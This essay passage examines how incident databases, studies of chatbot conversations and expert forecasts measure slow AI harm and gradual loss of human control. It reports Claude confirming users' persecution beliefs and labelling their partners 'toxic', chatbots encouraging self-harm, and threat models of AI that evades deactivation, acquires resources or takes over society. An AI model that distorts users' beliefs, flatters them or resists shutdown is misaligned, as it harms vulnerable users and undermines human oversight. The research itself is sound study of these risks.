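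The OECD's definition is the most inclusive of slow harm, but its method can split that harm into several incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. The twelve monthly stories could therefore become twelve incidents. Depending on the database, the same slow harm might count as zero, one or twelve incidents.

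The payments office that loses its trained staff wouldn't appear in any of them at first, because it makes every payment on time. If its AI failed in year fifteen, the AIID's editors would probably date the incident to the day of the failure, about eight years after the office became unable to manage without the software.

This preference for events is deliberate. The AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides from a government workshop, reports that the founders rejected "hazards" as a name for their entries because it was "not event-y". The choice was reasonable because an editor can check whether a car hit a cyclist, when it happened and what software was driving, but can't check in the same way whether people are losing their judgement.

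In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded the harm, victims and cause of each of 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked video, contributed to 198 of them. Li and colleagues warn that such data are unlikely to capture harms not triggered by a single event, such as the loss of human creativity and critical thinking.

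Slow harms sometimes produce visible incidents. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after a flood of AI-written stories, and Li and colleagues created a new category for this kind of burden. But they chose not to guess whether an incident was an early sign of something larger, such as a long decline in the value of human writers. That was sensible, since researchers can agree more easily on past events than on predictions.

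One of the study's main findings is that most of the 499 incidents hurt people who had not used the AI themselves, such as the subjects of faked pornography. Li and colleagues note that addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, which the count misses, may fall largely on users. If so, a longer measurement window could change who appears to bear most of the harm.

### Issues and variants

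The AIID's editors had noticed part of this problem by 2022, when they had a backlog of reports that seemed important but described no incident. At least nine were about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had not accepted these because none documented the system misidentifying someone.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two new categories. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The checkpoint reports could count as issues until someone documented a misidentification. A *variant* is an incident that involves the same system and causes as an earlier one and results in similar harm, so the next misidentification would be a variant of the first.

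The database can record slow harm as an issue, but an issue entry doesn't measure how large the harm is. Atherton and McGregor file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. A survey showing that half of a country's tax offices could no longer work without AI would probably go in the same category as a laboratory demonstration that altered street signs can fool image recognition software. A count of incidents alone would leave both out.

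Variants are more useful for harm that repeats. Editors could record the benefits agency's 400 refusals in a year as one incident and 399 variants, then add them up over any number of years, but someone would still have to report every refusal. Variants must also involve the same system, so the category would not cover a gradual decline in fact-checking caused by people using ten different chatbots.

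### Why a rising count may not mean more harm

By the middle of 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn against treating growth in these totals as growth in danger, because a count mixes three things. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database.

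If people use AI twice as much and journalists report three times the share of harms, the number of reported incidents rises sixfold even if each use is as dangerous as before.

The last term especially disadvantages slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and tell others, and then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and accept it. If a sudden harm had an 80% chance of getting through each stage and a slow one had a 40% chance, about 26% of sudden harms would reach the database, but only 0.4% of slow ones. Halving the chance at every stage makes a harm 64 times less likely to be entered.

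In one case study, Mengesha and colleagues looked at Americans who turned to chatbots about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They searched for cases in which a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, and found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, so the twelve covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that range.

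They then estimated the totals from surveys, traffic figures and data from OpenAI.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to every other chatbot. If they are about right, the typical conversation became much safer while the number of bad ones rose by two-thirds. The share of conversations that go badly is the right measure for testing a new safeguard, but a health service deciding how many counsellors to hire needs the total.

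### Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude

A company can avoid the gaps in news coverage by studying conversations directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study looked at individuals instead of society as a whole.

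The study treats people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which takes three forms:

- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could lead the user to believe something false. In one group of severe cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them.
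- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what mattered to the users themselves.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over a decision or action that depends on personal values. Some users had Claude write every message in a romance, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

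The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability, for example during a mental health crisis.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, from the 1.5 million transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on each form and condition as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. The system grouped similar cases and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without anyone reading the private chats.

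The researchers checked the model's ratings against human judgements on a separate set of conversations. More than 95% came within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones.

When cases are this rare, small error rates matter a lot. The study rated 76 in every 100,000 conversations as severe for reality distortion. If the model had wrongly given that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of the 76 would be mistakes. The first screening step also lost a little over 10% of the conversations that should have gone through, which could make the count too low. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not high-precision estimates.

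The table gives the main results, with the number of conversations each would imply for a chatbot that has 100 million a day.

| What the study found | Share of conversations | Out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

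Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer than for reality distortion, but still above one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for any of the three forms, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An average across all conversations therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use the product. If Claude attracted more of them, the average would fall even if its advice on relationships didn't improve.

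The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because the model could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Somebody who sends a disastrous message may not want to discuss it with the chatbot that wrote it. Counts of potential harm, on the other hand, include conversations that lead to no harm. Some people who ask Claude whether to leave a partner will ignore the answer, and others will get good advice.

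### Why users liked the flagged conversations

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three forms. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

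This is to be expected from a rating with a short window. A user who has just heard that a suspicion is correct may feel relieved and grateful. Any damage to a friendship comes later, when the user can no longer rate the response.

Users' preferences matter because companies use them to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores responses during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the answers were disempowering. This result is better than the thumbs data might suggest, but it also means that this part of training would do little to correct the problem.

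### The rise during 2025

The same ratings provide the study's only evidence of change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift from programming towards personal problems can't explain the whole increase.

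The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could produce such a rise by themselves. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about basic errors. A new model fixes the errors, and those 300 users stop leaving ratings. The same 50 conversations are now 7.1% of rated conversations instead of 5%. The trend is a good reason to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

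### One in a thousand, many times over

If one in 1,000 conversations involved a severe case, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 severe cases a day, or 36.5 million a year. The one-in-1,000 rate is rounded up slightly from the study's rate for reality distortion.

The risk also adds up for each user. Someone who has three conversations a day reaches 1,000 in eleven months. By the formula used earlier for the flooded house, the chance of at least one severe case is

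1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%.

At the study's own rate of 0.076%, it is 53%. Both results assume that every conversation carries the same risk, independently of the others, which is probably untrue. A person who is convinced that colleagues are plotting is likely to raise it again tomorrow, while a programmer may go years without discussing anything similar.

The next table shows how much this assumption matters. In both columns, 1,000 people have 1,000 conversations each, and one conversation in 1,000 is severe.

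| | Independent cases | Concentrated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one | about 632 | 20 |
| Severe conversations per affected person | about 1.6 | 50 |

Researchers who judge each transcript alone can't distinguish between the two columns, which call for different responses. In the first column, most people have at least one severe conversation, so the company should change how the model behaves for all users. In the second, twenty people are in serious trouble, and the most urgent task is to get them help.

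Rating each transcript separately can also hide a severe case completely. The study's scale reserves "severe" action distortion for users who outsource many decisions across several areas of life. Suppose someone asks Claude whether to quit a job on Monday, move house on Tuesday and get divorced on Wednesday. This might count as severe in one long conversation, but if the user starts a new chat each day, each chat could be rated moderate or mild, even though the AI is deciding just as much of the person's life.

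Even a perfect count would omit some slow losses, because the study doesn't treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Its example is people who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS. This standard is reasonable for individuals, who can't keep up every old skill. But the clerks in the payments office could forget how to do their work by hand without holding a false belief or acting against their values, and none of their conversations with the AI would need to be flagged.

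### Following the same people over time

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure Mengesha and colleagues used in their estimates. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to more than 60 million, if they are different people each week. The weekly rate would be the same either way, and only a study that follows users from week to week could show where in that range the true total falls.

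Such a study could also reveal a decline that a steady average hides. Suppose people use a chatbot for five months before they leave and newcomers replace them. The share of their conversations that show signs of dependence is 1% in the first month, then 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% in the months that follow. If the company always has equal numbers of users at each stage, its monthly report will show 5% every time, even though every user is becoming more dependent. The company could see this by comparing users with their own first month, because that baseline doesn't change when new people arrive.

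Following people over time would also help separate cause from effect. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability and heavy reliance tended to appear alongside higher disempowerment potential. One transcript can't show whether troubled people turn to Claude or whether relying on Claude makes their troubles worse. Researchers would have a better chance of telling if they knew how people were doing beforehand. They could also ask people again six months later whether they still thought the advice had been good.

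Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and analysis of several sessions together. They cite two trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' psychological health or wellbeing. Randomised trials isolate the AI's effect better than observation does, because people's lives change over a year whether or not they use a chatbot.

Privacy is the main obstacle to longer measurement windows. It restricted the researchers to single transcripts, and because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, they had to use rated ones to study the trend. Deleting old chats protects users, but it also caps the length of any measurement window. A company could resolve much of this conflict by asking a few thousand volunteers for permission to keep their records for several years, although people who agree may not be typical.

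Researchers would also have to track volunteers who stopped using the product. If those who felt little need for a chatbot gradually quit, the remaining group would look more dependent each year even if nobody in it had changed.

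## Forecasts of AI catastrophe within five years, by 2100 and over a thousand years

Incident databases and chat transcripts cover harm that has already happened. Researchers estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened by asking people for forecasts. A forecasting question has to specify what would count as a catastrophe and the date by which it would have to happen, so it usually has both an event window and a forecast horizon.

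### Ten per cent of humanity within five years

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has used nearly the same definition of catastrophe in two large projects. The first, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the institute's research director explained in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The second, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents estimate how likely it is that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of some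 five-year period will die by its end.

Suppose AI killed 2% of the population every year, on top of ordinary deaths, and ignore births. About 160 million people would die in the first year, more than twice as many as now die annually from all causes. Because each year's 2% applies to a smaller population, the toll would be 9.6% in the first five years and in every five-year period after that. After fifty years 64% of humanity would be dead, and neither project would have recorded a catastrophe. At 2.2% a year, both would have recorded one within the first five years.

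The tournament also asked about human extinction. That question has a horizon but no event window, because the speed of the deaths doesn't matter. If the 2% annual losses began in 2030, about 24% of the population would still be alive in 2100. The correct answer to both questions would be "no", even though about three-quarters of humanity had died.

Nobody would overlook deaths on that scale, so this gap affects how people score forecasts more than whether they notice the danger. A bigger problem is that the definition never counts a loss of control that kills nobody, whether it happens quickly or slowly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could become richer and still lose all influence over their governments, which could happen without adding to the death toll.

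The event window is short for a good reason. In well under twenty years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start would die of ordinary causes. A fifty-year version of the question would therefore have to count only extra deaths, which would require an estimate of how many people would have died without AI.

It can also be hard to say where one event ends and the next begins. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) looked for years in the past century when pandemics killed more than 0.0118% of the world's population, which would be about a million people in 2029. It found twelve such years, but only four occasions when deaths rose from below the threshold to above it. Four outbreaks in a century imply a 34% chance of at least one in the next ten years, while counting the twelve years as separate events would give 72%. The lower figure better predicts whether a new pandemic will start,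 but it doesn't measure how long one lasts.

### What experts forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, using the 10% definition.

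| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold, so even a comparison between two scenarios can depend on the horizon.

Cumulative probabilities can only rise as the horizon gets longer, so these figures have to be converted to hazard rates to show directly whether experts expect the danger to grow. Under rapid progress, a 1% chance of catastrophe over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 is about 0.2% a year. Of the 99% of futures that avoid catastrophe through 2030, 4 percentage points end in one by 2050, which is also about 0.2% a year. Of the remaining 95%, 5 points do so by 2100, or about 0.1% a year. The yearly risk is therefore about half as large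 after 2050 as before it, even though the cumulative probability rises to 10% by 2100.

This calculation is approximate because it subtracts one median from another. Suppose three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20% by 2050, and at 10%, 5% and 20% by 2100. The median rises from 5% to 10%, even though only the first expert sees any further risk after 2050. Researchers with the individual answers could calculate each expert's hazard rates first and then take the median.

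The question covers only mass death, so a falling hazard rate also doesn't mean that experts expect people to be more firmly in control after 2050. Some forecasters doubted that deaths would ever reach 10% because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. That argument is reasonable for visible disasters but weaker for a slow loss of control, which may not produce any disaster for governments to react to.

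The panel also forecast a much smaller catastrophe, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Because the threshold is lower, researchers may be able to score the forecasts within a few years, but the question still requires an event.

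### A short horizon with a wider outcome

In late 2025, researchers in another study kept the horizon to five years but covered a wider range of outcomes, asking experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT Sloan, they chose five years because it was near enough for grounded judgements and far enough ahead to include risks that are still emerging. According to MIT FutureTech, they asked the experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming business as usual.

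The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. Results counted as catastrophic if they included at least a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The last criterion doesn't require any deaths and could include much of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

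These probabilities are far higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, mainly because the thresholds are far lower. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population. The financial threshold also seems to have no event window. The panel's median experts expect the FBI to receive reports of $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, ordinary American fraud would pass the $100 billion threshold and count as catastrophic. The panel's $100 billion question would exclude the same losses because they come from many separate crimes.

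Without an event window, a forecast can count slow harm, but it can also count harm that few people would call a catastrophe. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about each kind of outcome separately, so that readers could distinguish a collapse of democracy from five years of costly fraud.

### Counting countries instead of deaths

The panel's one question about a level, rather than an event, is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two are now, China and Russia. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040 but, if AI progresses rapidly, gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

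This is a stock measure, so only a democracy's score in 2040 counts, whether the democracy collapses in a week or decays over fourteen years. Forecasters can also revise their answers each year as the index changes, and researchers don't have to decide which coup, election or emergency law was the decisive event.

Because the classification still has a threshold, eight democracies could all decline for years while staying just above the authoritarian category, and the count would remain at two. A forecast of the average score would show that decline. The count could also change because the list of large economies changed, even if no government did.

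An authoritarian state can still be under human control. A dictator who uses AI to watch citizens has taken power from most people, but at least one person may still be in charge. Conversely, a country could keep its elections and its high score after its politicians had come to depend on AI. The question is a good one about democracy, but it covers only part of gradual disempowerment.

### Sceptics and worried experts over a thousand years

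The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's experts gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 9%. The medians for extinction were 6% and 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and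 the concerned group's was 20%.

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The catastrophe had to begin before 2100 but could continue long afterwards. One sceptic realised partway through the project that a disaster this century would count even if the last people died in 2220, and raised a forecast as a result. The definition therefore handles slow harm quite well. But an AI-run economy might grow very quickly, in which case a catastrophe would count only if the population fell below one million.

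The groups were much closer on a second set of questions about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one bad outcome from AI, and the median concerned participant 40%. These closer forecasts don't establish that the groups agreed about the danger and disagreed only about its timing, because the researchers had changed the outcomes as well as the horizon. The new list added a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country.

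An appendix to the report gives the chance of the wider set of outcomes before 2100, which lets readers separate the two changes.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | about 20 points |
| Wider bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | about 27 points |
| Wider bad outcomes over 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

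Measured as a ratio, most of the convergence came from widening the outcomes, with the horizon still at 2100. In percentage points, the wider outcomes increased the disagreement and only the longer horizon reduced it. The ratio is more useful for judging whether the sceptics consider the risk negligible, and the percentage-point gap is more useful for deciding how much to spend this century. Each group had eleven people, so small differences in these medians mean little.

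The wider list would count the slow killing described earlier, because a loss of 2% a year halves the population in 35 years. It also includes low well-being caused by AI's "decentralized effects on society", which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe than any question about mass death is. But it still wouldn't count a comfortable but powerless population as a catastrophe, and would place it in the best outcome if people's well-being were above 8 out of 10.

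### When AI becomes the main force in the world

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To qualify, AI would have to dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

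A horizon of 2100 therefore includes most of what the concerned group feared but ends 350 years before the sceptics' median date. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep needing people, and thought that robots and the spread of AI through the economy would take longer. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

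Another sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, questioned the assumption that an AI hostile to people would act within a human lifetime. Blake argued that an AI that doesn't age could sterilise humanity slowly, in a process that might begin this century and finish long after the forecast period ended. The moderator replied that such an AI might have reasons to hurry, since humans could build a rival to it. Blake accepted that such scenarios were possible but didn't find them likely. If Blake is right about the pace, a forecast of deaths by 2100 could be very low even if extinction were already inevitable by then.

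The displacement question has no event window or fixed horizon, so it is better suited to gradual change. But it doesn't distinguish a good future from a bad one. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded in replies to comments on its summary that people might freely choose to rely on AI advisers that served them well, and that the question is unclear about humans who gradually merge with AI.

One commenter estimated that the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected. In one of the commenter's scenarios, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and eventually own nearly everything, while the economy grows and nobody is killed. The institute answered that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived.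 It compromised on a narrower definition so that the question could be resolved, and its concerned advisers thought this covered enough of the risk. The institute plans to look for better ways of asking about AI's control of resources and power.

### Changing only the deadline

A survey from the autumn of 2023 provides a cleaner test of how the time horizon affects forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned different question wordings to AI researchers who had recently published at leading conferences. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group got the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

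| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI as the cause, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The deadline made no difference to the median and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. The answers varied so widely that a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers may have expected any catastrophe to come within a century, as the concerned group mostly did. Or they may have given a general impression of how dangerous AI is and paid little attention to the date.

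Answers to the third wording support the second explanation. That wording covers only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI, which are some of the catastrophes AI could cause. The probability should therefore be no higher than for the first wording, but the median answer was twice as high. If naming a cause can move answers in the wrong direction, a small difference between two horizons is weak evidence about the effect of time.

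Forecasts depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the question before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of AI progress. To measure the effect of a longer horizon, researchers should compare answers from the same people, or from randomly chosen groups, changing only the horizon in the question.

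The way a question expresses time can change the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by certain dates, and others for the dates by which that probability would reach certain levels. Respondents asked for dates put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Researchers forecasting gradual loss would do well to ask the question both ways and publish both answers.

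### The case against long horizons

If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays constant, even a small chance makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough horizon. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative probability is about 7% by 2100 and 63% over a thousand years. At 1% a year, it is about 52% by 2100 and almost 100% over a thousand years. Over ten thousand years catastrophe is practically certain in both cases, so forecasts at that horizon hide the tenfold difference in yearly risk.

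The thousand-year forecasts of Rosenberg and colleagues show a similar pattern. The next table gives an approximate hazard rate for each group, calculated from the group's median forecast for the wider set of outcomes.

| Period | Concerned | Per year | Sceptics | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

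The totals of 40% and 30% are similar, but the two groups spread the risk very differently over time. The concerned group's yearly risk is more than five times the sceptics' this century, but less than a tenth of it after 2200. The sceptics' three percentages add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians don't add neatly.

Nobody can score a forecast for the year 3023. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and it isn't clear how well their skill carries over to longer horizons. The tournament tried to get around this by paying participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. For now, this mainly measures how well they understand other forecasters. The institute plans to compare results from 2024, 2030 and 2050 to see whether participants who predicted one another's forecasts well also predicted events accurately.

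Forecasts of a rare event are hard to score even over a short horizon. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%. If nothing happens, the first gave that outcome a 99.92% chance and the second 99%, so four years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of which forecaster understood the risk better. Rosenberg and colleagues had the same difficulty finding questions that would settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

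Thorstad objects that people today can do little about risk in distant centuries, which is a reason to quote risk per period instead. One example is a hypothetical $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, then on one estimate of how often biological disasters happen, the programme costs between $50 and $200 per year of life saved, provided that it lowers the risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000.

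Supporters of long horizons can answer with what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If so, getting through this century safely would protect most of what comes after it. The concerned group's forecasts fit this pattern, with nearly all the risk before 2100. Thorstad's objection applies with more force to the sceptics' forecasts, which don't fit it. The choice of horizon therefore depends partly on whether most of the risk comes before 2100, which the two groups disagree about.

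Thorstad's figures cover only extinction. In a gradual loss of control, damage carries over from one period to the next, but forecasters can still quote risk per period if they state the condition at the start of the period. Suppose a country starts with full control and can move to partial control, then to none. Each decade it has a 20% chance of moving down one step, it can't move more than one, and it can't move back up. The chance that it has lost all control is zero after ten years, 26% after fifty and 62% after a hundred. A ten-year forecast of complete loss would miss this later risk, while a ten-year forecast of the first step would give 20%. Researchers could score the second forecast after a decade, then ask for a new one that starts from the state the country had reached.

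### A draft question about gradual loss of control

A better question would measure a level, require no deaths and have several dates, some of them close enough to score. The following draft tries to do this:

*At the end of 2035, 2045 and 2060, how many of the ten countries with the largest economies in 2026 will have lost control of AI in at least three of these public services: tax collection, benefit payments, the courts, policing and the electricity grid?*

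A government has lost control of a service if it could not replace the AI within two years of deciding to, while keeping the service at 80% of its normal level. It may replace the AI with people, ordinary software or a different supplier's AI that it can control. Independent inspectors judge this by running part of the service without the AI for a week and checking how long it would take to find staff and equipment for the rest.

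The criteria give sensible answers in some cases and poor ones in others.

| Case | Result under the draft | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes every tax assessment, but the authority could staff the work within a year | Control kept | Yes |
| People grow richer while no government can replace its AI | Control lost | Yes |
| An AI-designed disease kills 15% of people, but all the services survive | Control kept | Yes, though a separate question must count the deaths |
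| All ten governments lose two of the five services | No countries counted | No |
| Officials could replace the AI, but always follow its advice not to | Control kept | No |

The fourth case is easy to fix. The requirement of three services hides smaller losses, so the question should be how many of the 50 services, five in each of ten countries, governments have lost. The answer would then be 20 instead of zero. This count also helps forecasters who expect AI to take centuries to displace humans. Someone who expects this in 2450 would have to answer 0% to most questions about complete loss by 2060, but could still expect governments to lose six services by then.

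The two-year limit is harder to set because it acts as another window. The payments office from the first section needs 40 trained people and loses 10 of its original 100 every year. Suppose it could stop the losses at any time, and a college could then train 10 replacements a year. With a one-year limit for repairs, the office loses control in year eight, when it is 20 people short. With a two-year limit, it loses control in year nine. With a five-year limit, it never does, because even an office with no trained staff could recover in four years. The limit should depend on how long the public could manage without the service, which is probably days for electricity and months for a new tax assessment. A single limit for all five services would make forecasting simpler but less accurate.

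Inspectors should run the same tests in 2026, before anyone forecasts. Some governments may already be unable to replace software that their suppliers describe as AI, and forecasters need to know whether they are starting from zero such services or eight. Inspectors should also record examples of borderline decisions from this first round. Rosenberg and colleagues planned to settle one of their questions by asking a panel of economists whether AI had surpassed human performance, but a panel in 2060 might accept a degree of dependence that would have alarmed an earlier one. Later inspectors could use the 2026 examples to apply the earlier standard. They would also need to judge the evidence without relying on the systems under test.

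Some governments will refuse inspections, and those that have lost the most control may have the strongest reasons to refuse. Counting uninspected services as safe would reward secrecy, and leaving them out could make the world look safer as more countries withdrew from inspection. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately how many services will pass, how many will fail and how many nobody will be able to check.

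The last case in the table has no good fix. If officials have the staff, money and legal power to replace an AI but never want to, inspectors can't easily tell whether the AI is serving the public well or has shaped what officials want. They could look for important decisions in which a government rejected the AI's advice and carried out its own plan, but a government that gets excellent advice might rarely need to reject it. Forecasters should treat the count as a lower limit on the loss of control, since it measures only whether people could take a service back, not whether they would still think to.

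## Indicators that can detect a slow loss of human control

The inspections in that draft question would regularly measure how many services a government could take back from AI. Officials would then have to decide whether a lower number was a real decline or ordinary variation. Factory inspectors have the same problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. They use one kind of chart to detect sudden faults and another to detect small, lasting ones.

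### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a machine fills bags with 1,000 grams of sugar. The weights vary with a standard deviation of 10 grams, so about two-thirds of bags are within 10 grams of the target. Inspectors could monitor the machine with a control chart of the kind the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s. They would compare each sample with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the target, and ignore earlier samples. If the machine starts adding 10 grams too many, it can run for a long time before any bag exceeds the upper limit of 1,030 grams.

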